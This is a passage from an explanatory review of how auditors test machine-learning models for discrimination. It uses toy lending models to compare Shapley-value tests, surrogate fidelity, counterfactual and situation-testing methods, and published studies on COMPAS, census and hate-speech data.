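The researchers found similar patterns in the COMPAS, German credit and Adult data. Most of the fairness methods left smaller gaps between groups than the researchers' own method. But these methods were less accurate, and they either used the protected attribute or changed the model's reliance on at least one of the two inputs most correlated with it.

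Their own method trains the model with the protected attribute included and then averages that attribute out. In Model A, this means replacing G with its average of 0.5. The score becomes 3I − 1, without the district penalty that came from deleting G. With the threshold at 2, the averaged model approves all 500 high-income applicants, who make up half of each group. This is twice as many loans as before, so a lender with money for only 250 would need another way to choose among them.

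People can disagree about whether a shift in reliance is itself wrong. A regulator concerned mainly with approval rates might accept it in exchange for a smaller gap. The experiments also used only logistic regressions, so it is unclear how often more complex models behave this way.

### Comparing Shapley values between groups

An average can hide differences between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) develops a test that uses each person's Shapley values. The idea first appeared in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023). The auditor splits the data into three parts and uses the first to train the model, unless it already exists. The auditor uses the second part to calculate each person's Shapley values and train a classifier to predict the person's group from them, and the third to test the classifier. If the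 classifier's AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, Mougan Navarro says that the model gives equal treatment.

Ceccon and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute, but from the inputs themselves rather than their Shapley values. Their approach finds every input that could serve as a proxy, while Mougan Navarro's finds only those the model uses, because an unused input has a Shapley value of zero for everyone. If the classifier is linear, its coefficients also show which inputs reveal a person's group.

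Under Model B, people in district 1 have a Shapley value of −1 for district and everyone else has 1. A classifier that predicts group 1 whenever this value is −1 has an AUC of 0.8. Model A would pass the test, because the test leaves out the protected attribute's own Shapley value and the remaining ones look the same in both groups. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether a model uses the protected attribute directly.

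The test is stricter than a comparison of outputs. Each output is the sum of a person's Shapley values and a constant, so if the values have the same distribution in both groups, the outputs must too. But the outputs can have the same distribution even when the Shapley values don't. Suppose one input adds a point for everyone in group 0 and subtracts one for everyone in group 1, while another input does the opposite. Everyone gets the same score, but the Shapley values reveal each person's group perfectly.

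Mougan Navarro compared the two approaches on four prediction tasks with Californian census data from 2014, using boosted trees as the model. These are some of the AUCs for guessing a person's race:

| Prediction task | Groups | From outputs | From Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | White and Black | 0.570 | 0.613 |
| Employment | White and Black | 0.544 | 0.619 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.502 | 0.677 |
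| Same address a year ago | Asian and Black | 0.503 | 0.672 |

The Shapley values revealed more about the protected attribute than the outputs did in all 36 comparisons. In 16 of them, the outputs gave an AUC below 0.55, so the predictions looked almost the same for both groups even though they came from different combinations of inputs. When people were assigned to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

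However, a failed test is weak evidence of discrimination. In the earlier example, the lender approves loans on income alone, and 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have a high income. The Shapley values for income give an AUC of 0.65, so the lender fails, even though income may be a good reason to grant a loan. Nearly any model that uses an input with a different distribution in each group will fail in the same way, so the test finds the inputs that need a justification.

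The results are also relevant to the choice between simple and complex models. AUCs were lowest for decision trees with only one or two levels, and rose with depth before levelling off. However, a one-level tree uses only one input, which gives the classifier very little information.

### A large test on hate-speech detectors

In most of these examples the right answer is known in advance. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested importance scores on real language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. The comments came from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and each mentioned a group defined by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers removed comments with slurs, since a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

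The study used five models. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models, which the researchers trained for the task. The other three, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, answered yes or no when asked whether a comment was toxic. All five are small by the standards of 2026. The study left out models that write out their reasoning first, because their answers depended mostly on that reasoning and not on the words of the comment.

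To measure bias, the researchers replaced the words that name a group with words for another group and ran the model again. The unfairness of a prediction is

| f(x) − average of f(x′) |,

where f(x) is the probability the model gives to its answer for the original comment, and x′ stands for the versions about other groups. If a model is 70% sure that a comment about Black people is toxic, and 64% sure when the same comment is about white people, the unfairness is 6 points.

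The researchers then calculated importance scores for the group words using 16 variants of the common methods, and checked whether higher scores correlated with greater unfairness. They calculated the correlation separately for each group and each answer, then averaged the sizes of the correlations. These are some of the results for race on Civil Comments. Faithfulness here is the average fall in the model's confidence after the researchers hid the highest-scoring words.

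| Method | Correlation, BERT | Faithfulness, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Faithfulness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
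| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | not used | not used |

Occlusion worked best with BERT, and gradients combined with the L2 norm worked best with Qwen3-4B. Averaging the same gradients gave almost nothing, presumably because positive and negative entries cancelled. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did poorly on both models despite the uniqueness proof.

Faithfulness did not predict how well a method found bias. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through BERT's layers, was the most faithful method on that model but came well behind occlusion at finding bias. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Faithfulness tests cover every word in a comment, while the search for bias concerns only the words that name a group. The tests also hide words, while the measure of unfairness swaps one group for another. An auditor who chooses a method for its overall faithfulness may therefore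 choose one that is bad at finding bias.

The correlations for Qwen3-4B are modest. A correlation of 0.32 means that the importance scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. The scores still identified unfairness much better than asking the model itself. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its answers, it answered yes for 86 of 4,000 comments, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest. In contrast, the half of the comments with the highest L2 gradient scores had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

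An auditor who can swap the group words can measure this kind of bias directly, without importance scores. Swapping also takes less computation than occlusion, which took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because it reruns the model repeatedly. The scores are more useful when the auditor doesn't have a complete list of words to swap. In one check on gender, the researchers calculated importance scores only for common pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The scores found bias about as well as before.

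Low average importance for the group words also did not reliably identify the least biased version of a model. The researchers compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each of the others, most of them adjusted to reduce bias. Measuring unfairness on a few hundred separate comments worked better, and for the prompted models it ranked the versions perfectly. An importance score can help an auditor decide which of one model's predictions to examine first, but a company can't use a low average to show that its model is fairer than a competitor's.

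The study also covers only words that name a group. Other researchers have found that hate-speech detectors are biased against African-American English, a dialect that can reveal a writer's race without mentioning it. Swapping "Black" for "white" does not measure that bias, so the study does not show whether importance scores would detect it.

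## When do feature-importance scores miss or invent discrimination?

To calculate a Shapley value, a program replaces the inputs it treats as unknown. In the examples so far, it drew the replacements at random from the whole population. It can instead draw them from people who share the applicant's known inputs, so that someone from group 1 gets the district of another member of group 1. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) defines Shapley values this way. The choice of method can determine whether a model that ignores group appears to use it.

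### Importance for an input that the model ignores

Take the same high-income applicant from group 1 and district 1, whom Model B (3I − 2Z) refuses with a score of 1. With matched replacement, a program that knows only the applicant's group averages over group 1, where 80% of people live in district 1. The expected scores are:

| Known inputs | Random replacement | Matched replacement |
|---|---|---|
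| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| District | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group and district | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With matched replacement, group lowers the expected score by 0.6 if the program adds it before district, and by nothing if the program adds it after. Group's Shapley value is now the average of these effects, −0.3, although group is not in the formula. District lowers the score by 1 if it comes before group and by 0.4 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is −0.7. Income still adds 1.5, so the values add up to the applicant's score: 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 1.

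This is false as an account of how Model B works, because changing the applicant's group leaves the score at 1. Matched replacement also gives different explanations to people whom the model treats identically. A high-income applicant from group 0 in the same district gets the same score and is also refused, but that applicant's Shapley values are +0.3 for group and −1.3 for district. A lender that sent these explanations would tell one applicant that group membership had hurt and the other that it had helped, and both statements would be wrong.

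The −0.3 is useful as a warning about proxies. Random replacement gives this applicant's group a value of zero, which doesn't show that the penalty on district 1 falls mostly on group 1. With matched replacement, the value for members of group 1 is −(q − 0.5), where q is the share of group 1 in district 1 and also the share of group 0 in district 0. The value is zero when both groups are spread evenly across the districts and −0.5 when they live in entirely separate districts. Because it depends on where people live as well as on the model, it is partly what Fahimi and colleagues call a diagnosis of society.

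Complete separation also limits this warning. Group and district would then get −0.5 each under both Model A and Model B, although Model A uses group and ignores district, so nobody could tell from these values which input a model used.

An auditor who has data on group can calculate both versions. For the applicant from group 1, Model A gives group a value of −1 with random replacement and −0.7 with matched replacement, while Model B gives 0 and −0.3. A value that is zero with random replacement but negative with matched replacement suggests that the model uses a proxy. However, random replacement can produce very unlikely people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and a model's output for such a person may mean little. Matched replacement needs enough real people with each combination of known inputs, and such people become scarce as the number of inputs grows.

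### How recoding changes the ranking

Importance scores also depend on how the data describe a person. Hwang and colleagues tested this with boosted trees and 2018 census data from Virginia. The models predicted who earned more than $50,000, using eight inputs for 46,144 people, and who had public health insurance, using 16 inputs for 25,524 people.

For one person in the income data, age was the most important input. The researchers grouped ages into 12 bands of equal width, replaced each age with the median of its band and recalculated the Shapley values. Age fell to fifth place, although the model was the same and both explanations were consistent with its prediction. In other cases age moved by as many as 20 places. The data has only 16 inputs, but the program presumably splits categories such as race into several yes-or-no inputs. When age had ranked first, it often dropped three to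 five places.

A simplified version of the researchers' example shows why this happens. Suppose four applicants are aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, and a model's score is age divided by 10. The average score is 4 and the youngest applicant scores 3, so age gets a Shapley value of −1. If we sort the ages into "under 50" and "50 or over" and give everyone the median age of their band, the 30-year-old counts as 40. The average score rises to 4.25, and the value for age shrinks to −0.25 because the wide band makes an unusually young applicant look typical.

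Race is sensitive to recoding too, because developers often merge small categories. In the Virginia data, merging white and Black people, or white and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. Everyone in a merged category has the same value, so an explanation can't show any difference between them. If the model is also trained on the merged category, it can't use that difference directly, although it may still use proxies. But if the categories are merged only for the explanation, the model may still use race even as the importance score for race falls. An auditor should therefore ask for scores based on the inputs that the model actually uses. When race is split into several yes-or-no inputs, Hwang and colleagues add up their scores to get the total for race.

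Feature-importance methods can also disagree about the same prediction. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. According to LIME and integrated gradients, the patient's body mass index counted towards the prediction, but according to SHAP it counted against it. Two auditors using different methods could likewise disagree about whether age had harmed a loan applicant, even if both calculated the scores correctly. They could not settle the disagreement by agreeing on the best method, since *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no method was best in all the conditions it covered.

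### Averages that hide a gap

Auditors who want to know how a model treats a group have to combine many individual explanations. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) do this by averaging LIME or SHAP importance scores within each group and comparing the averages. They also remove the protected attribute and examine which other inputs gain importance. They conclude that explanations have potential for detecting bias, but that auditors need to be careful about choices such as how they combine the scores.

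In the lending example, these choices affect whether district's importance differs between the groups. With random replacement, district's average value under Model B was 0.6 in group 0 and −0.6 in group 1. But one of the averages that Papanikou and colleagues use ignores signs. Every applicant's value is either 1 or −1, so district's importance on that measure is exactly 1 in both groups.

Which cases are explained can also hide the gap. To examine differences in approval rates, Papanikou and colleagues calculate LIME and SHAP scores only for favourable decisions. Model B approves only high-income residents of district 0, so all 250 successful applicants have the same Shapley values, whichever group they belong to. Those values do not show that 200 of the 250 are from group 0. Among refused applicants, the average Shapley value for district is 0.33 in group 0 and −0.78 in group 1. An auditor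 who looked only at the Shapley values of approved applicants would miss a gap that counting approvals by group would reveal.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Rudin objected to surrogate models because they are sometimes wrong. They can also be wrong more often for one group than another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on two kinds of black box, using data on finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. A company that reports only average fidelity may overstate how well its explanations work for the people most at risk of discrimination.

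The researchers also proved how these errors affect an audit. If "gap" means group 1's approval rate minus group 0's, then

surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error in group 1 − average error in group 0.

The error for an applicant is the surrogate's decision minus the model's, with approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0. It is +1 when the surrogate approves someone the model refused and −1 when it refuses someone the model approved.

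Two surrogates for Model B illustrate this. One is the auditor's earlier surrogate, 3I − 0.4 − 1.2G, and the other is the best linear fit using income alone, 3I − 1.

| | Model B | Surrogate with income and group | Surrogate with income only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 0 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group 1 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Fidelity, group 0 | – | 90% | 90% |
| Fidelity, group 1 | – | 90% | 60% |

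The income-only surrogate makes Model B look fair. The surrogate wrongly approves 10% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and this 30-percentage-point difference exactly cancels the model's real gap. An auditor who checked the surrogate's fidelity separately for each group would notice that it is lower for group 1.

That check would not catch the surrogate that uses income and group, because its fidelity is 90% in both groups. It wrongly approves 10% of group 0 and wrongly refuses 10% of group 1, so it shows a gap of 50 points instead of 30. Auditors therefore need to compare the direction of the errors as well as their number.

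Balagopalan and colleagues tried to even out fidelity across groups by giving some groups more weight when training the surrogates. This reduced the differences in some settings but did not eliminate them.

Later research found similar problems in explanations of language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to four BERT-type models and GPT-2. Much of their data was pairs of sentences differing only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". They scored the explanations on seven measures, covering how faithful each explanation was, how complicated it was and how much it changed when the text was slightly altered. All six methods could produce significant gender differences on all seven measures.

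Dhaini and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the explanation methods, because the differences persisted in models trained only on an unbiased dataset. However, two of their tasks were identifying the gender in a sentence and recognising gender stereotypes. Gender matters much more in these tasks than it should in a loan decision, where the differences might be smaller. The researchers also converted COMPAS records into text, which is closer to a real decision.

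Language models can also write the explanations, which can introduce further errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that such explanations were less faithful mostly for women and young employees, because of the values of their other inputs rather than the protected attributes themselves. The explanations mentioned protected attributes only 1.1% to 6.8% of the time. Outside a dataset on student performance, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers that the predictive model had not used those attributes.

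These disclaimers had drawbacks. Explanations that contained one mentioned secondary inputs less often (10.7% against 23.6%), and non-white applicants received more disclaimers. Students in poor health also received explanations that wrongly listed their health as having counted against them, so a student could reasonably have suspected discrimination that had not occurred. Withholding the protected attributes from the language model removed both problems. But a language model without access to an applicant's race can't reveal that the predictive model used it, so this remedy makes sense only if someone has already tested for direct use of the protected attributes.

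### The impossibility theorem

More careful calculation can't eliminate all these errors. In 2022, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used importance scores can be no better than random guessing as a guide to a model's behaviour. The theorem has two conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Linear means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
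- The model comes from a "moderately rich" class, one that allows many different shapes of relationship between inputs and output. Neural networks easily qualify.

A small example shows how completeness can cause trouble. Suppose two models score people only by age, and each age group contains a fifth of the applicants:

| | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
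| Model D | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Models C and D both have an average score of 3, and both give 4 to an applicant in their fifties. Any complete method that uses the average as its reference must therefore give age a value of +1 for this applicant under either model. If the applicant were in their sixties, the score would rise by a point under Model C and fall by a point under Model D. The +1 correctly shows that people in their fifties score above average, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the lender penalises older applicants.

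The problem disappears if the auditor knows that the model is a straight line, because the auditor can then calculate the slope from the value of +1 and the applicant's distance from the average age. But Model D is not a straight line, and a neural network can take far more complicated shapes.

The theorem shows that a method's mathematical properties do not guarantee a correct answer, so an auditor has to test whether the method works for the question at hand. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this question has to be concrete, such as how income affects the predicted probability that someone will default. The theorem does not rule out useful importance scores, and Wang and colleagues found that some helped to identify biased predictions by hate-speech detectors.

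Once the question is concrete, the auditor can often answer it without importance scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that simply running the model many times can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. For Models C and D, the auditor needs only one extra run, with the applicant's age changed to the sixties. Questions about several inputs at once need more runs.

### What an auditor needs from the company

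Direct testing also protects against deception. A model's owner can manipulate explanations to hide the model's use of race, according to research reviewed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications. An auditor therefore can't treat a company's explanations as proof that its model is fair.

The auditor needs to run the model on real applicants' records with only the protected attribute changed. The auditor must also know that the company uses this model to make its decisions, and can check by running it on past applicants' records and comparing the outputs with the decisions those people received. Copies of decision letters from the applicants would be better evidence of those decisions than a file the company prepared for the audit. Changing only the protected attribute misses proxies, so to find them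 the auditor also needs the real decisions broken down by group.

Popoola and Sheppard describe post-hoc methods as "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. They argue that this kind of fairness depends on what would happen if someone's protected attribute were different, which records of past decisions can't show without assumptions about cause and effect. In their example, two loan applicants are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income.

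This is a strong argument against relying on records alone, and the example also shows a weakness in the simplest direct test. Changing only the applicant's group might leave the decision the same, because the approval hides the unequal treatment of debt and income. But an auditor who can run the model can also vary debt for each group, which would show that debt counts more against one of them. Running the model can't show whether discrimination elsewhere caused one group's applicants to have more debt. To determine that, the auditor needs assumptions about cause and effect, or evidence from outside the model.

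### Can a quality check identify a false explanation?

Real decisions also make it possible to test an explanation that someone else has produced. Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE, based on the idea that the most important inputs should be good predictors of the model's decision. For each person, it works as follows:

1. Take the few inputs that the explanation ranks as most important.
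2. Find other people in the data who are similar to this person on those inputs.
3. Predict the model's decision for this person from its decisions for those people.
4. Count the explanation as correct if the prediction matches the model's actual decision.

An explanation's mark is the share of the check's predictions that are correct. In the lending example, explanations of Model B that list income and district get 100%, because everyone with the same income and district gets the same decision. Explanations that list income and group get 90%. For example, the model approves 200 high-income members of group 0 and refuses 50, so the check predicts approval for all 250 and is wrong about 50.

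Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two older checks. One alters the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, on the assumption that this will change the output a lot. The other alters the lowest-ranked inputs, which should change it very little. The researchers used ten models built from the German credit data, the COMPAS data and a dataset on crime in American communities. Each model made its decisions from sex or race alone, but the researchers modified it to mislead LIME or SHAP. They wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected attribute as the most important input and others naming something else.

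AXE gave the true explanations higher marks than the false ones for all ten models. The true explanations got between 0.955 and 1, and no false explanation got more than 0.793. The check that alters the highest-ranked inputs failed for three models, and the check that alters the lowest-ranked inputs failed for seven. Together they were wrong half the time, so a good mark from either would have given little reassurance.

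The test was fairly easy for AXE because each model depended on a single input, which was enough to predict nearly every decision. A real lending model may use dozens of inputs, and race might change the decision only for applicants close to the threshold. An explanation that left out race could then still score well on AXE.

AXE also measures how well an input predicts decisions, not whether the model uses it. If the two groups in the lending example lived in entirely separate districts, group would predict Model B's decisions as well as district does. Explanations that wrongly listed income and group would then score 100%. AXE is therefore least able to distinguish direct use of group from use of a proxy when the proxy is strongest. An auditor with access to the model could tell the two apart by changing each applicant's group and rerunning the model, even if nobody in the data had the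 resulting combination of group and district.

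## What can comparing individual cases reveal?

An auditor can switch an applicant's group and rerun the model to compare the real applicant with an invented one who differs only in that entry. The auditor can also change other entries, find a similar real applicant, or examine the past borrowers whose data the model learned from.

### Changing only the protected attribute

Under Model A (3I − 2G), switching group turns a refusal into an approval for every high-income member of group 1. That reverses 250 of the 500 refusals in group 1 and none of the 250 in group 0. Under Model B (3I − 2Z), switching group reverses no decisions.

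In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) applied this test to random forests trained on five public datasets. They call it explicit bias when switching the attribute reverses the prediction. In data on American law students, 45 non-white students would have got the favourable prediction if they had been white, and three white students would have got it if they had been non-white. In the Adult data, 13 women would have got a high-income prediction if they had been men, and one man would have got it if he had been a woman. In the Catalan data, seven of the 28 foreigners predicted to reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been locals. The test found no reversals in data on violent crime in American communities. Auditors should switch people in both directions because, as the law and Adult results show, the same attribute can count against some people and in favour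 of others in a complex model.

Auditors should also switch attributes together. As with occlusion, changing one input at a time can miss a penalty that either of two inputs triggers. For example, if a model penalizes anyone who is black or a woman, a black woman would still be penalized if only her race or only her gender were switched.

### How many outcomes can one person get?

In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measure how widely a model's output varies with the protected attributes. They hold a person's other inputs fixed, try different protected values and sort the outputs, which run from 0 to 1, into bands 0.05 wide. k is the number of bands that contain at least one output. If k is 1, the protected attributes hardly affect this person's output, whereas if k is 20, they can move it across almost the whole range.

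People with a high k can be rare, so the researchers built a search tool called HyFair. It first describes two copies of a neural network as a set of linear constraints, gives both copies the same unprotected inputs, and looks for the largest difference in their outputs. HyFair counts a difference above 0.05 as a discriminatory case. It then searches at random for people with a higher k, sometimes accepting a lower k to avoid getting stuck.

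The researchers tested 20 networks, 12 trained on the Adult data and eight on a bank's marketing records. HyFair found more discriminatory cases than an earlier tool, Fairify, in 17 of the networks. With the best search method, the highest k averaged between 16.5 and 20 in the Adult networks and between 6 and 9 in six of the bank networks.

A high k does not mean that discrimination is common. Two Adult networks reached 16.5 and 19, but only 0.4% of the cases HyFair generated for the first were discriminatory, compared with 88% for the second. A k of 10 or less also does not prove that any decision would change, because ten bands fit below 0.5 and a lender might refuse everyone in them. If age is a protected attribute, k can also be high simply because the output rises steadily with age.

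HyFair also trains a decision tree to describe the people for whom k is high. For the network where k reached 19, Akash and colleagues used the tree's rules to block predictions for such people. This reduced the number of discriminatory cases found from 2,245 to 955. Retraining the networks on discriminatory cases was less reliable, and in one network it raised the share of discriminatory cases from 57% to 81%.

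The researchers considered the other two bank networks certified as fair, so they left them out of the later search. But Fairify had found discriminatory cases in both, so HyFair's failure to find any did not prove the networks were fair.

### When the altered person could not exist

Suppose the two groups in the lending example lived in entirely separate districts. Model A and Model B would then make the same decision about every real applicant. Switching an applicant's group would still reverse decisions under Model A but not under Model B, because the test creates people who live in the other group's district. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* proves a general version of this result. If some combination of facts reveals the protected attribute with certainty, two models can agree about every real person even though one passes the switching test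 and the other fails it.

The paper therefore looks for a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the person's other facts are. A program removes each fact in turn and restores it if the decision could change without it. Under Model B, living in district 1 guarantees refusal because nobody there can score more than 1. The paper treats such an explanation as a sign of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected attribute but fits real people from only one group.

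Its main example is Yahya, an invented male applicant. A small neural network trained on simplified German credit data rates him as a good risk. The explanation for this rating lists five facts, including that he is single and wants to buy a car. No woman in the data was single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation fits only men, even though it doesn't mention sex.

The paper then checks whether a woman with equivalent qualifications would get the same rating. The facts about age, savings and loan length stay the same, but marital status can differ. The woman also gets a good rating, so the paper concludes that the decision about Yahya was fair despite the proxy. That conclusion depends on which facts the auditor treats as equivalent for men and women.

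The definition of a proxy is also very strict, because a single exception is enough to rule one out. In the original lending example, "lives in district 1" does not count as a factor in proxy discrimination because 100 members of group 0 live there, although 80% of the district's residents belong to group 1. The strictness also makes the method sensitive to gaps in the data. The paper's background knowledge rules out single women who want to buy a car, yet its appendix uses such a woman, Hawa, to show how to calculate an explanation.

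### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Counterfactual explanations can change any input, which makes them useful for finding proxies. Under Model B, the lender refuses 300 people in group 0 and 450 in group 1. These are the smallest changes that would get them a loan:

| Smallest change | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| District only | 50 (17%) | 200 (44%) |
| Income only | 200 (67%) | 50 (11%) |
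| District and income | 50 (17%) | 200 (44%) |

The people in the first row have a high income and live in district 1. Moving them to district 0 raises their score from 1 to 3. District is the deciding change for 200 of the 450 people refused in group 1 (44%) and 50 of the 300 refused in group 0 (17%).

PreCoF, short for Predictive Counterfactual Fairness, turns this comparison into a test for what its authors call implicit bias. The developer trains the model without the protected attribute, and the auditor calculates for each input j

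PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group).

CoF is the share of a group's refused members whose decision would change if only input j changed. For district, the share is 44% in one group and 17% in the other, a difference of about 28 percentage points. For income, the shares are 11% and 67%, a difference of −56 points. District is therefore the input to investigate. The auditor still needs to know each person's group, even though the model does not use that information.

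PreCoF tries every input. For numbers, it tests values that divide the data into ten equal parts, and for categories it tests up to ten common values. The search is this thorough because a company could hide a proxy by choosing which explanation to give. For example, if either a different postcode or $1,000 more in savings would get someone a loan, the company could mention only the savings. Goethals and colleagues want independent auditors to run the test so that the company does not choose which explanations to show.

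The test also includes changes that a person could never make. Advice to a refused applicant should suggest only realistic changes, but restricting the test in the same way can hide discrimination. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, all the men who apply for a job are tall and all the women are short. A method that allowed only realistic changes could never show that a woman would have got the job if she were taller.

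The table shows the input that PreCoF ranked first in each dataset. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Data and protected group | Top input | Gap with protected attribute | Gap without it | Gap without top input either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Catalan offenders, foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
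| Violent crime, black communities | Births to unmarried parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| School grades, girls | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law students, non-white | Admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

The 11.9 figure for Catalonia is doubtful because the two rates printed beside it differ by only 6.0 points. In the Adult and crime data, removing the top input barely changed the gap. Other inputs, such as "husband" in the Adult data, carried similar information.

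The school data show how direct use of sex and use of a proxy for it can have opposite effects. Girls had higher average grades than boys, 12.25 against 11.41, and the model that used sex gave girls a direct advantage. Switching the recorded sex would have improved the prediction for three boys and no girls, so an auditor who used only this test would have reported a bias against boys. But more girls attended the school with lower average grades, and attending it lowered a student's prediction. Removing sex from the model took away the girls' advantage and left the school penalty, so the gap in favour of boys grew from 4.3 points to 11.5.

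PreCoF considers only inputs that affect decisions, unlike methods that look for a characteristic to account for the gap. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented pupils. The model passes two of five boys and one of five girls, and fails anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. It doesn't use hobbies, but grouping the pupils by hobby appears to explain the whole gap because the boys play football and basketball while the girls dance and play music. PreCoF identifies school, because changing it would reverse the decision for all four girls who fail but only one of the three boys.

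PreCoF's main weakness is that it changes only one input at a time. Under Model B, it finds no explanation for the 200 low-income members of group 1 who live in district 1, because their predictions would change only if both district and income changed. PreCoF may therefore find few explanations for a group that the model places far below the threshold. In the COMPAS data, every input appeared more often in explanations for people who were not African-American, because African-American defendants with unfavourable predictions were further from the threshold.

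### Comparing a person with their nearest neighbours

An auditor who cannot run the model can compare real people instead. In situation testing, a legal method for uncovering discrimination, testers compare pairs of similar people who differ in a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted it to records of past decisions:

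1. Choose a member of the protected group.
2. Find the k most similar people in that group and the k most similar people in the other group, without using the protected attribute to judge similarity. (Here k is a number of people, not of bands.)
3. Subtract the refusal rate among the neighbours in the other group from the rate among those in the protected group.
4. Treat a large difference as possible discrimination.

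Take a high-income member of group 1 who lives in district 1. Under Model A, the lender refuses all of this person's nearest neighbours in group 1 and approves all those in group 0, so the refusal rates differ by 100 percentage points. Under Model B, the nearest neighbours in both groups live in district 1, so the lender refuses them all and the difference is zero.

The second result depends on including district when matching similar people. If the auditor matches people on income alone, and the samples are typical, Model B refuses 80% of the neighbours in group 1 and 20% of those in group 0, so the difference becomes 60 percentage points. An auditor who includes district is accepting it as a legitimate reason to treat people differently, so the choice of inputs partly determines in advance whether the audit finds discrimination.

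*From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes this kind of test's need for a distance measure as a drawback. Lenders and Calders responded with an algorithm that learns from the data how much weight to give each input. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) presents the method as a way to judge whether a particular person was treated fairly. Learning the weights avoids arbitrary choices by the auditor, but someone still has to decide whether an input with a large weight is a good reason for a refusal.

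### Changing what group membership affects

The comparisons so far change a person's group and hold the other inputs fixed. But if group membership affects where people live, the applicant might have lived elsewhere as a member of group 0. Kusner and colleagues accounted for such effects in their 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if its prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly.

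The calculation requires a causal model, which describes how each characteristic depends on other characteristics and on unrecorded personal factors. The auditor first infers the unrecorded factors from the person's actual data, then changes the person's group, and finally recalculates everything that depends on group.

For the same high-income applicant from district 1, Model B's result depends on the causal model:

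| Assumption | Chance of approval as a member of group 0 |
|---|---|
| Group has no effect on where people live | 0% |
| Belonging to group 1 moves some people into district 1 and nobody out of it | 75% |
| The district someone would live in as a member of one group reveals nothing about where they would live as a member of the other | 80% |

The 75% follows from the shares in district 1. If 20% of people would live there whichever group they belonged to, they make up a quarter of the 80% who would live there as members of group 1. The other three quarters would have lived in district 0 as members of group 0. All three assumptions can fit the same records. The first assumption could be true if the groups were religions that people tended to adopt from their neighbours.

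In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) combine this approach with the comparison of neighbours. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Their causal model assumes that being a woman lowers both. They use it to estimate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who have her actual salary and balance, while the new method compares women like her with men whose salary and balance are close to those estimated for her as a man.

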